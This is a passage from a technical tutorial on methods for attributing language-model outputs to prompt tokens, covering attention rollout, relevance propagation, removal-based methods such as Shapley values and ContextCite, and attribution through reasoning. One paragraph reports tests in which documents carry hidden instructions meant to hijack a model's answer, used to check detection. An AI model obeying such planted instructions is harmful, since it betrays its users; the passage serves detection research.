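Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

In an example with three tokens and two layers (all numbers invented), the third position in the second layer puts weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on the three positions. In the first layer, the first position can attend only to itself, the second splits its attention equally between the first position and itself, and the third has weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first token's rollout score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.49. The second token gets 0.47 and the third gets 0.04. The second token is seven times as important as the first by raw attention in the second layer, but about equally important by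 rollout.

Over dozens of layers, this correction goes too far. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so each multiplication moves more weight toward the start of the prompt, regardless of the words there. Many versions also add each position's own list to the calculation, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* that rollout sums over every path through the network, including many faint ones, which blurs the map. Rollout also still ignores the values and the feedforward blocks.

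Lan and colleagues gave 350 questions to Llama-3.1 8B, each with a text containing the answer, and measured how highly each kind of map ranked the answer's tokens. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores. Their own method, which takes the largest attention weight on each token in each layer and multiplies these weights across the layers, scored 0.601. Under this method, a token needs strong attention in every layer to score well. Attention therefore contains useful information about which tokens matter, but rollout loses most of it.

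Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, using a test that depends less on what people expect to see highlighted. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then kept only those tokens, zeroed the rest, and recorded it again. The table gives the second probability minus the first for Llama-3.1 8B, so higher is better.

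| Method | Completing facts | Answering from a text | Judging film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |

Mean attention beat integrated gradients on all three tasks, which is better than the 2019 experiments would suggest. It gives a decent rough ranking of tokens and needs no extra computation, but it doesn't show whether "positive" counted for or against the answer.

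### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the whole computation, including the values and the feedforward blocks. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. The method starts at the output with relevance equal to the target and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, to find which attention heads mattered, and stopped before the input. To make a heatmap, one continues down to the embeddings and adds up the relevance within each token.

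The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. Suppose two inputs add 3 and 1 to a number, giving 4. If that number has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 3 and 1. If its relevance is only 2 because later layers made less use of it, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5.

Scores have opposite signs when some inputs raise the output and others lower it. Suppose inputs of 3 and −2 sum to an output of 1, and that output has a relevance of 1. The first input receives 3/1 × 1 = 3 and the second receives −2/1 × 1 = −2. The second score is negative because that input reduced the output, and the two scores still sum to 1.

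Inputs that nearly cancel cause trouble. With 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 30 and −29. To prevent such explosions, the usual formula adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i adds to number j, zⱼ is the total, and R is relevance. With ε at 0.1, the scores in the example shrink to 15 and −14.5. They now sum to 0.5, so half the relevance has disappeared.

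*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for layers that only multiply by fixed weights and add, this rule without ε gives the same scores as input times gradient. In a network made up entirely of such layers, removing an input (setting it to zero) would also give the same scores. The methods differ only where a network does something else, such as in the activation function of a feedforward block, which applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. LRP passes the relevance through the activation function unchanged, since each output has only one input. Attention and normalisation have many inputs per output, so they need their own rules.

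### The rules in AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) supplies a set of these rules for language models. Attention multiplies a weight by a value. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. Input times gradient gives 2 to the weight (0.5 × 4) and 2 to the value (4 × 0.5), for a total of 4, which is twice the amount to be divided. An earlier version of LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the weight as a constant and gives the full 2 to the value. AttnLRP gives 1 to the weight and 1 to the value.

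With the attention weight held constant, "little" gets credit for the information it supplied, given that the model attended to it. AttnLRP also passes relevance back to the query and key that produced the weight, so it gives credit for why the model attended to "little" as well. Some of that credit goes to the colon, where the query came from.

To get from the weight back to the query and key, the relevance must pass through the softmax. The proportional rule fails there because a softmax has an output even when its inputs are all zero. Two inputs of zero produce weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and neither input contributed anything to them. AttnLRP uses the softmax's gradient instead, which leads to the rule

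Rₓᵢ = xᵢ (Rₛᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rₛⱼ)

where x are the inputs, s the resulting weights, and Rₓ and Rₛ their relevance. Inputs of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1.5 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first input receives 1 × (1.5 − 0.73 × 1.5), or about 0.4, and the second receives 0. The softmax absorbs the other 1.1. Arras and colleagues justify this by treating the weights a softmax produces from zero inputs as a built-in constant that belongs to no token. The price is completeness, because the scores in an AttnLRP map generally don't sum to the target.

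Normalisation layers rescale the list of numbers at a position to a standard size. Doubling every number leaves the result the same, so the gradient in that direction is zero, and input times gradient sums to zero across the list. If a tracing method used input times gradient here, all the relevance passing through the layer would cancel out. Treating the divisor as a constant fixes this, because the layer is then linear and the proportional rule works.

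These rules are workable conventions, but other conventions would give other maps. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting the credit equally at each multiplication gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. With either grouping, setting any of the three numbers to zero would reduce the output by 24. A heatmap can therefore depend on how a programmer grouped the steps of a calculation, even when the grouping has no effect on the model's answers.

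You et al. also compared the two treatments of attention on BERT, a Google model from 2018, using film reviews. Holding the attention weights fixed matched the effect of removing each word more closely than AttnLRP did, mostly because of the middle and later layers. They suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the difference. If the inputs to a softmax are large but similar, the weights look nearly equal and the gradient gives little information, although removing one word could change the output a lot. But AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or restore many tokens in order of score. It is therefore hard to say which treatment is better in general, and the comparison by Arras et al. suggests that neither may be.

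### A comparison on subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues compared both versions of LRP with ALTI-Logit, a method from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023). Each layer adds its result to the list at each position, so the final list is a sum of what all the layers added. ALTI-Logit uses this sum to split the target into parts. It traces the parts that came from attention back to the tokens by holding the attention weights fixed and multiplying the contributions across layers, much as rollout does with raw weights. It doesn't trace the parts that came from feedforward blocks, and the heatmap doesn't show them, so the token scores sum to the target only when those parts are added.

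The test used about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences, cut off just before a present-tense verb (BERT saw the whole sentence with the verb hidden). In each, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in number, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The target was the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. Arras and colleagues kept only correct predictions and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

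| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| LRP, attention fixed | 68.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient size | 77.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Input times gradient | 29.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

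ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP performed best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar parts. In example maps from Llama, ALTI-Logit also put a lot of colour on the invisible token that opens the text. Gradient size scored only slightly above random on the Llama models, which is a reason to distrust quick gradient maps of these models.

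Agreement with a linguist's expectations is only evidence of plausibility, but this test comes closer than most to measuring faithfulness. A model that chooses the right verb despite a misleading noun must have found out somewhere whether the subject is singular or plural, and few words other than the subject show this ("these" is one). However, the prompts average only 11 tokens for GPT-2 and Llama, so success here is weak evidence that a method works on prompts of thousands. Two of the researchers who ran the comparison had also worked on AttnLRP, but they reported ALTI-Logit's wins on GPT-2 plainly. They also found a mistake in ALTI-Logit's original evaluation, which took the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even if it belonged to another verb. With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's ranking score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

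A word's colour was less reliable than its rank. In Llama-3.2 1B, only 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, and this was still the best result of any method for that model. Other words often received positive scores, so a faint red word in such a map may mean very little.

### Token Distribution Dynamics

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, don't use propagation rules. They apply the model's last matrix and softmax to the list at any position or layer, not only the final one. This gives a set of probabilities that can be read as a provisional guess at the next token. They tried this on five models, including LLaMA2 7B. After "Some boys discover", for example, one guess was "themselves". The guesses moved fairly steadily toward those of the final layer.

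Their method, Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD), scores a token by how much these probabilities change when it arrives. The forward variant works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the whole prompt.
2. At each position i, read the final layer's probabilities for the next token and compute rᵢ = pᵢ(target) − pᵢ(foil).
3. Score token i by the change, cᵢ = rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁. The first token's score is r₁.

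The backward variant runs the model on the last token alone, then on the last two, and so on until the prompt is complete. Each token's score is the change in the final prediction when it joins the front. The bidirectional variant adds the two scores. For the film review, with "negative" as the target and "positive" as the foil, the scores might look like this (invented numbers, but consistent with the probabilities of 74% and 22% used earlier):

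| Token | The | film | offers | very | little | positive | . | Sentiment | : |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Backward | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Bidirectional | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.01 | −0.54 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.52 |

The forward and backward rows each sum to 0.52, the actual difference between the two probabilities, and the bidirectional row sums to twice that. The forward variant gives the colon all the credit because neither answer is a likely next word until the colon appears. Feng and colleagues recognise this weakness and recommend the backward variant when accuracy matters more than speed. The backward variant avoids the problem by starting with "Sentiment:" in place, but it is closer to deleting text than to tracing a prediction. It also feeds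 the model prompts that start mid-sentence, such as "little positive. Sentiment:". Despite the method's motivation, neither variant uses the guesses from the earlier layers.

TDD did well in Feng and colleagues' own tests on short grammatical prompts. They blanked the tokens in LLaMA2 7B's prompts from the highest score to the lowest and measured the probability of the target relative to the foil. This averaged 52.0% with TDD's bidirectional variant and 57.1% with integrated gradients (lower is better).

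They also used the scores to steer the output of GPT-2. In one experiment, they took 1,225 prompts known to produce toxic text, set a list of toxic words as the target, and blanked the 15% of prompt tokens with the highest scores. An automatic rating of toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.20. In another, they replaced the highest-scoring token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "negative", and the share of continuations with negative sentiment rose from 48% to 87%.

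Feng and colleagues credit these results mainly to TDD finding the right tokens, but in their control experiments, choosing tokens at random produced most of the effect. Blanking random tokens lowered toxicity to 0.31, more than 60% of the full effect. Replacing a random token with "negative" raised the share of negative continuations to 81%, or 85% of the full effect. Evidently, putting the word "negative" anywhere in a short prompt is usually enough to make the continuation negative. TDD still did better than random choice, and it also beat contrastive gradients (0.24 for toxicity and 85% for negative sentiment at best). The toxicity experiment is better evidence that TDD finds the right tokens, since it only removes words.

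### Grad-ELLM and Information Flow Routes

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. In each layer, the method takes the gradient w of the target logit with respect to the attention output at the final position. This gradient shows which numbers in that output matter for the answer. To score a token in that layer, the method multiplies its value vector by its attention weight and, entry by entry, by w, then adds up the entries and sets negative results to zero. It then combines the layers. The score accounts for the values and the target, which raw attention ignores. But it discards evidence against the answer, and it credits each position with everything the position holds, including information from earlier words. Huang and Chan also replace the softmax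 weights with more even ones, because softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on one or two tokens. Comparison scores of 5, 3 and 1 would give softmax weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, whereas Grad-ELLM rescales them to 1, 0.5 and 0. This makes the map smoother, but the model did not use those weights. In Huang and Chan's own tests, the method did well when they removed the highlighted words and had no clear lead when they kept them.

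Information Flow Routes, by Ferrando and Voita (2024), treats the model as a network of routes. The method starts from the final position in the last layer and gives each of the vectors that were added together there a share of importance according to how close it is to their sum. It drops those below a threshold and repeats the procedure for the rest, back to the input. The result is a diagram of the main routes, which can also be used to derive token scores. The procedure needs only one forward pass. However, it explains how the vector at the final position was formed, not why one word scored higher than another, which may be why it does badly in tests built around one correct answer. In the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues, it scored −4.3 on completing facts, 12.4 on answering from a text and −0.5 on film reviews, worse than random on two of the three tasks. It seems more useful for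 studying the model's internal routes than for highlighting a prompt.

### Cost and missing rules

Most of these methods take little compute. LRP and AttnLRP need one forward and one backward pass, and ALTI-Logit needs two forward passes. On LLaMA2 7B, Feng and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds per prompt for forward TDD, 0.6 for contrastive gradients and 0.91 for bidirectional TDD. The time for bidirectional TDD would grow quickly with longer prompts, because its backward part runs the model once for every token.

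The larger difficulty is adapting a method to each model. The original ALTI-Logit code worked only with GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. Arras and colleagues had to adapt its attention and normalisation steps for Llama, and they left out BERT because supporting it would have required a substantial redesign. LRP also needs adapting, but less. For instance, it needs the product rule for Llama's feedforward blocks, which multiply two lists of numbers together, but not for GPT-2's.

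Two developments make this easier. Arras and colleagues show that standard gradient software can compute LRP scores if certain numbers, such as the divisor in a normalisation layer, are treated as constants. This requires changing only a few layers, and on Llama-3.2 1B it ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as LXT, the software library released with AttnLRP. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to the elementary operations that the software records during a forward pass. The aim is to cover any architecture without writing rules for each model.

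When a rule is missing, the software usually gives no error message. It falls back on the ordinary gradient and returns a heatmap that looks normal. For example, the activation function in Llama's feedforward blocks is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 1 its output is 0.73, but input times gradient is 0.93, so the relevance grows by 27%. At z = −1, only about a quarter of the relevance is passed on. These errors accumulate over the layers. Early implementations of LRP for transformers left out the rule for activation functions. Other rules may still be missing, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the existing ones neglect the role of token positions.

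Arras and colleagues suggest checking the version of LRP with fixed attention by setting all the model's biases (the constants added in its layers) to zero, running it again, and seeing whether the token scores sum to the new target. A large gap points to a missing or faulty rule. The check doesn't work for AttnLRP, because its softmax rule loses relevance by design, or for older variants that rescale the scores to sum correctly, because they would pass even with a rule missing.

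## Making a heatmap by removing or replacing parts of the prompt

Removal methods take out part of the prompt, run the model again and measure how far the probability of the target output falls. They need access only to the model's output probabilities, but they require many runs. They differ mainly in which parts of the prompt they remove together.

Suppose a prompt contains a landlord's letter of 1,000 tokens, or 40 sentences, and a short question that always stays in place: on what day of the month is the rent due? The model answers "the 5th". (All numbers about this letter are invented.)

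### Leave-one-out removal

The simplest method removes one part at a time:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the target, such as the log-probability of "the 5th".
2. Remove one part, either a token or a sentence, and measure the target again for the same answer.
3. Score the part by the fall in the target, put it back and move on to the next.

In symbols, with F for the target, x for the prompt and x₋ᵢ for the prompt without part i:

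scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x₋ᵢ)

In step 2, the software feeds the model the original answer and reads off the probability of each of its tokens in a single run, so the model doesn't write a new answer. Scoring the letter therefore takes 1,001 runs by token or 41 by sentence.

Leave-one-out goes wrong when parts of the prompt can stand in for each other. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Without "doctor", the model can guess from "patient" that the story involves a doctor, and vice versa. Both words therefore get low scores, and "his" gets the highest.

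### Fitting a linear model to random removals

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes several parts at once:

1. Make many versions of the prompt, each with a random selection of parts removed.
2. Run the model on each version and record the target.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the target from which parts are present: F ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing.
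4. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of part i.

Each weight is roughly the average effect of including that part as the other parts vary. LIME also gives more influence to versions that resemble the original prompt. An ordinary fit has one unknown for each part plus the constant b, so it needs at least 1,001 runs for the letter's 1,000 tokens or 41 for its 40 sentences. In practice it needs several times as many, because interactions between parts act as noise.

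### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute them for a prompt, start with all the parts removed and put them back one at a time in a random order. Each part earns the rise in the target when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

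The sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't include part i. |S| is the number of parts in the set, n is the total number of parts, and F(S) is the target when only the parts in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. The scores have the completeness property, with the reference input being the prompt with all its parts removed.

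Exact Shapley values require a run for every possible combination of parts. The usual shortcut is to average over a sample of random orders. These are the numbers of runs for the letter:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 41 |
| Ordinary linear fit | at least 1,001 | at least 41 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 99,902 | 3,902 |
| Shapley values, exact | about 10³⁰¹ | about 1.1 trillion |

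If each run takes a tenth of a second, leave-one-out takes 4 seconds for the 40 sentences, 100 random orders take six and a half minutes, and exact Shapley values would take about 3,500 years.

### A fact stated twice

Suppose the letter states the due date in two sentences, and the probability of the right answer is 1 if the prompt includes at least one of them and 0 if it includes neither.

Suppose a prompt contains two copies of the same information, and either copy is enough to raise the output's probability from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, because removing one leaves the other. Shapley values give each copy 0.5, because only the copy added first raises the probability, and each copy comes first in half of all orders. Integrated gradients split the credit in the same way for the function min(1, x₁ + x₂).

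The linear fit can give either answer, or something in between, depending on how many sentences it removes. A copy gets credit only in versions where all the other copies are missing. If the fit removes each sentence independently with probability r, then with enough samples each of k copies gets a weight of rᵏ⁻¹:

| Method | Each of two copies | Each of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
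| Linear fit, removing 10% of sentences | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Linear fit, removing 50% of sentences | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.33 |

All of these numbers correctly describe the same model, but they measure different things. A score of 0 means that deleting this sentence alone would change nothing, which is what an editor shortening the letter needs to know. A score of 0.5 means that the sentence gets half the credit for an answer that the letter made possible. An editor who sees two zeros and deletes both sentences removes the information the model needs to answer, and one who reads 0.5 as the effect of a single deletion will wrongly expect the answer's probability to halve.

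Removing a copy shows only how the output changes, so neither score shows which copy the model used. The scores would be equal even if the model took the date from the first copy and ignored the second.

One remedy is to remove parts in groups. Testing every pair of sentences in the letter takes 780 runs, but testing every pair of tokens would take 499,500. Chang and colleagues instead search for the set of k tokens whose joint removal lowers the probability of the response the most. They use one gradient calculation to choose a starting set, then repeatedly swap a token in the set for one outside it and keep the swap if the probability falls further. The method doesn't rank the tokens within the set, and the user must choose k. If k is too small to cover every copy of a repeated fact, the search can miss that fact. The section on stability discusses RISE, a 2026 method for redundant prompts.

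### Replacing words with likely alternatives

To avoid the unnatural text that removal can leave behind, Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, fill the gaps with guesses from RoBERTa, a second model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Their method scores the prompt's tokens for one output token at a time:

1. Give every prompt token a random starting score.
2. Replace a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's guesses and measure the fall Δp in the probability of the output token.
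3. Add log[(1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp)] to the score of each replaced token and subtract the same amount from all the others. If the probability falls by 0.4, the amount is 0.85.
4. Repeat from step 2 until RoBERTa can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and the output token still ranks among the model's top three predictions.

A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, so the map can't show evidence against the output. Zhao and Shan average three runs to reduce the effect of chance.

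Blanking "5th" in the landlord's letter shows how the model answers without that date, whereas replacing it with "1st" shows how it answers with a wrong one. If the letter gives the date twice, blanking one copy changes nothing, but replacing one makes the letter contradict itself, and the probability of "the 5th" may well drop. However, if the second model guesses "5th" as the replacement, the prompt stays the same and an essential word looks unimportant.

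Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, all now long outdated. Their main tests blank random parts of each token's embedding, with the amount depending on the token's score, and measure how much the output changes. ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 averages over tasks or models. On prompts where one word largely determines the next, as "Japan" determines "Tokyo", it scored 5.40 on one measure, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients, 0.41 for LIME and 0 for random scores. But in a simpler check on one GPT-2 model, ReAGent's top tokens included the decisive word in 93% of prompts, compared with 98.7% for integrated gradients.

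It is also unclear whether fluent replacements make the map more faithful. When Zhao and Shan used random words from the vocabulary instead, the results were better in 10 of 12 comparisons. But random words took roughly 9 to 35 times as many steps, so RoBERTa's main advantage is speed. Even with RoBERTa, the smallest GPT-2 model needed 244 steps on average. With two model calls per step and three runs, explaining one output token of a short prompt takes roughly 1,500 calls, compared with about 50 for leave-one-out.

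The averaging method of Shilpika and colleagues also relies on replacements. A token's score can be negative, which means that the response would be more probable, on average, with other tokens in that position. In one test, Llama-3.2 1B gave a muddled answer to a question about a short text labelled "Passage". The token "age", the second half of that label, had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence" in its place. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer, and so did the nonsense word "Passentence". This is only one case, but it shows how a negative score can help identify a change that improves the prompt.

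### ContextCite

For a long prompt, it is often enough to know which sentences mattered, and usually only a few did. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to reduce the number of runs. In each run, it removes each sentence with probability one half and records the probability p of the original response. It then fits a linear model to log[p/(1 − p)], which has no upper or lower limit. A linear model fitted to p itself can predict impossible values, such as a probability of 1.25 when both copies are present in the example of the fact stated twice.

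The fit uses a technique called LASSO, which chooses the weights to minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where yⱼ is the measured value for version j of the prompt, vᵢⱼ shows whether sentence i is present in it, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. An ordinary fit can't determine 98 weights from 32 runs, but LASSO can often find the few that matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs on a context of 98 sentences were enough to identify the two mainly responsible for the response.

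Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3 8B and Phi-3 mini with questions about documents and summaries of news articles. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attention, gradient size, text similarity and leave-one-out. One of the datasets averages 166 sentences per context, so leave-one-out needs about five times as many runs there. Both measures score a method on how well it predicts what happens when sentences are removed, which is what ContextCite learns to do. The results show that it does this well with few runs, but they can't show that removal is the right definition of a contribution.

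A more practical test used documents containing hidden instructions meant to hijack the model's answer. ContextCite ranked these instructions first in more than 95% of cases, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each. In one apparent failure, Phi-3 mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite highlighted a sentence about a protester setting himself on fire instead of the hidden instructions. The model still refused when the instructions were removed, so the highlighted sentence was the real cause of the refusal.

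### Learning to predict the effects of removal

ContextCite starts from scratch with every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pay most of the cost once per model. Their method, AT2, scores a part of the prompt by a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

scoreᵢ = Σₕ θₕ aₕᵢ

Here aₕᵢ is the attention from the response to part i in attention head h, and θₕ is a learned coefficient that sets how much to rely on that head. Training adjusts only these coefficients, of which Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024, and leaves the language model unchanged. For each of 2,000 example prompts, the software hides a random half of the tokens 32 times, and each time measures how probable the original response still is. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with these measurements.

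Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, AT2 can score a new response without removing any parts of the prompt, in less than half the time of one ordinary run. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per response, so AT2 takes less total computation after about 2,000 responses.

In tests on Llama-3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 mini, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each response. It was clearly better than gradient size and the plain average of attention over all heads, which did badly on Phi-3.5 mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 is therefore a good choice for making maps for thousands of responses from one open model. However, it needs access to the attention weights, and its training prompts have half their tokens missing, so the coefficients may partly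 reflect how the model behaves on badly damaged text.

### Models that return only text

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can still run each version of the prompt repeatedly and count the short answers, but small effects take many runs to detect. If removing a sentence lowers the share of right answers from 74% to 54%, about 90 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 74% to 72%, the same chance requires about 7,700 runs of each version. At 90 runs per version, a leave-one-out map of the letter's 40 sentences would take about 3,700 runs, including those of the full letter, and would detect only the larger effect.

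Counting doesn't work for open-ended answers, because two samples almost never match word for word. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA) for this case:

1. Collect a set of answers to the original prompt, 40 in their code.
2. Replace one word with a close synonym, such as "accused" for "defendant", and collect another 40.
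3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives answers with similar meanings similar lists.
4. Compute the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set.
5. Repeat for other synonyms and average the results.

Subtracting the average distances within each set removes the variation that would occur anyway. In an invented example, answers from different sets are 0.30 apart on average, and answers within the two sets are 0.20 and 0.22 apart. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.30 − (0.20 + 0.22) = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain this, the method shuffles all 80 answers into two random groups 500 times. If 10 of the shuffles produce a distance of at least 0.18, the p-value is 0.02.

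The method takes a lot of computation. With three synonyms per word, the model has to generate 6,040 full answers for a prompt of 50 different words. DBSA also averages the p-values over synonyms, which can hide real effects. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.50 average 0.17, although two of the three synonyms clearly changed the answers.

A synonym keeps most of a word's meaning, so DBSA measures sensitivity to wording. A word can be essential to the answer and still score low because its synonyms lead to the same answer. The method is therefore better at finding word choices that affect the answer when they shouldn't than at finding the evidence for an answer.

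Rauba and colleagues illustrate their method but do not test it against known answers. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which they take as a sign that the model is stable. That may be right, but a test with 40 answers can miss a moderate effect, and a ranking of words with no detectable effect may be mostly noise. The correlation between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's word rankings fluctuated with few samples and stabilized as they added more. It is therefore safer to run the method twice on the same model and trust only the highlights that appear both times.

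### When to choose removal

Removal is the natural choice for predicting how an edit to the prompt would change the output, or when the model's weights are unavailable. Leave-one-out is the best starting point for a short prompt. For a long document, removing different sets of sentences and fitting a sparse model to the results takes less compute, and it detects facts stated twice, which leave-one-out misses. Shapley values are worth the extra compute when there are few parts and the scores must add up to the total effect. For example, dividing credit among five retrieved documents takes only 32 runs.

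When the removals are random, the first check is to repeat the procedure with a different random seed. If the top sentences change, it needs more runs. It also helps to set aside about 20 versions of the prompt, predict their targets from the scores and compare the predictions with the real values. If they disagree and more runs don't help, the parts probably depend on each other too strongly for a linear fit.

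When a removal damages the remaining text, words such as "of" and "the" get high scores, or almost every removal lowers the target by a similar amount. With whole sentences, the damage usually involves pronouns and headings. If the letter introduces "Ms Okafor" in one sentence and calls her "she" in the next three, removing the first sentence makes the others ambiguous, and the first sentence's score includes the effect of that ambiguity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in documents with titles by keeping each title as long as at least one of its document's sentences remained. Where no such rule is possible, sentences that depend on each other can be treated as one part and removed together.

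## Explaining long answers and written-out reasoning

Language models now often write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short final answer, and one heatmap per output token doesn't help explain a response that long. A 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token response would produce 500 maps with half a million scores in total, and many of the maps would only explain predictable words, such as "the" after "in".

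The usual remedy is to add together the maps for each output token. Walker and Ewetz (2025) object in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this gives every output token equal weight, including tokens that did not affect the answer. Mapping only the final answer avoids this problem but misses any influence that passed through the model's earlier words.

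Suppose a prompt reads "The train leaves at 9:40 pm. Give the departure in 24-hour time." The model writes "That is 21:40" as its reasoning and then answers "21:40". If we remove "9:40" from the prompt but keep the reasoning, the probability of the answer hardly changes, because the model can copy "21:40" from the reasoning. "9:40" therefore scores close to zero, although the model could not have worked out the time without it.

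Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, looked for this effect in Qwen3 8B, using a puzzle in which the model must follow a chain of variable assignments through irrelevant text. As the written reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores included 26% of the relevant prompt tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% of them when it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example, but the effect is expected, since the reasoning usually contains the answer or something close to it.

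### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz propose passing credit back through the reasoning. Their method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), works with almost any of the attribution methods described so far:

1. For each response token, score every earlier token in both the prompt and the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each response token's scores by their total, so that they sum to 1.
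4. To explain an output, follow every path from it back to the prompt, multiplying the scores along the way, and add up the paths that end at the same prompt token.

In the train example, the scores after step 3 might look like this:

| | "24-hour" in the prompt | "9:40" in the prompt | "21:40" in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "21:40" in the reasoning | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| "21:40" in the answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

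"24-hour" gets 0.2 directly from the answer and another 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 through the reasoning, for a total of 0.28. "9:40" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, all of it through the reasoning. A direct map would show only "24-hour".

For longer responses, a matrix formula adds up all the paths at once. If A is the table of scores, with one row per token and zeros in the rows of prompt tokens, the total influence is

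Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

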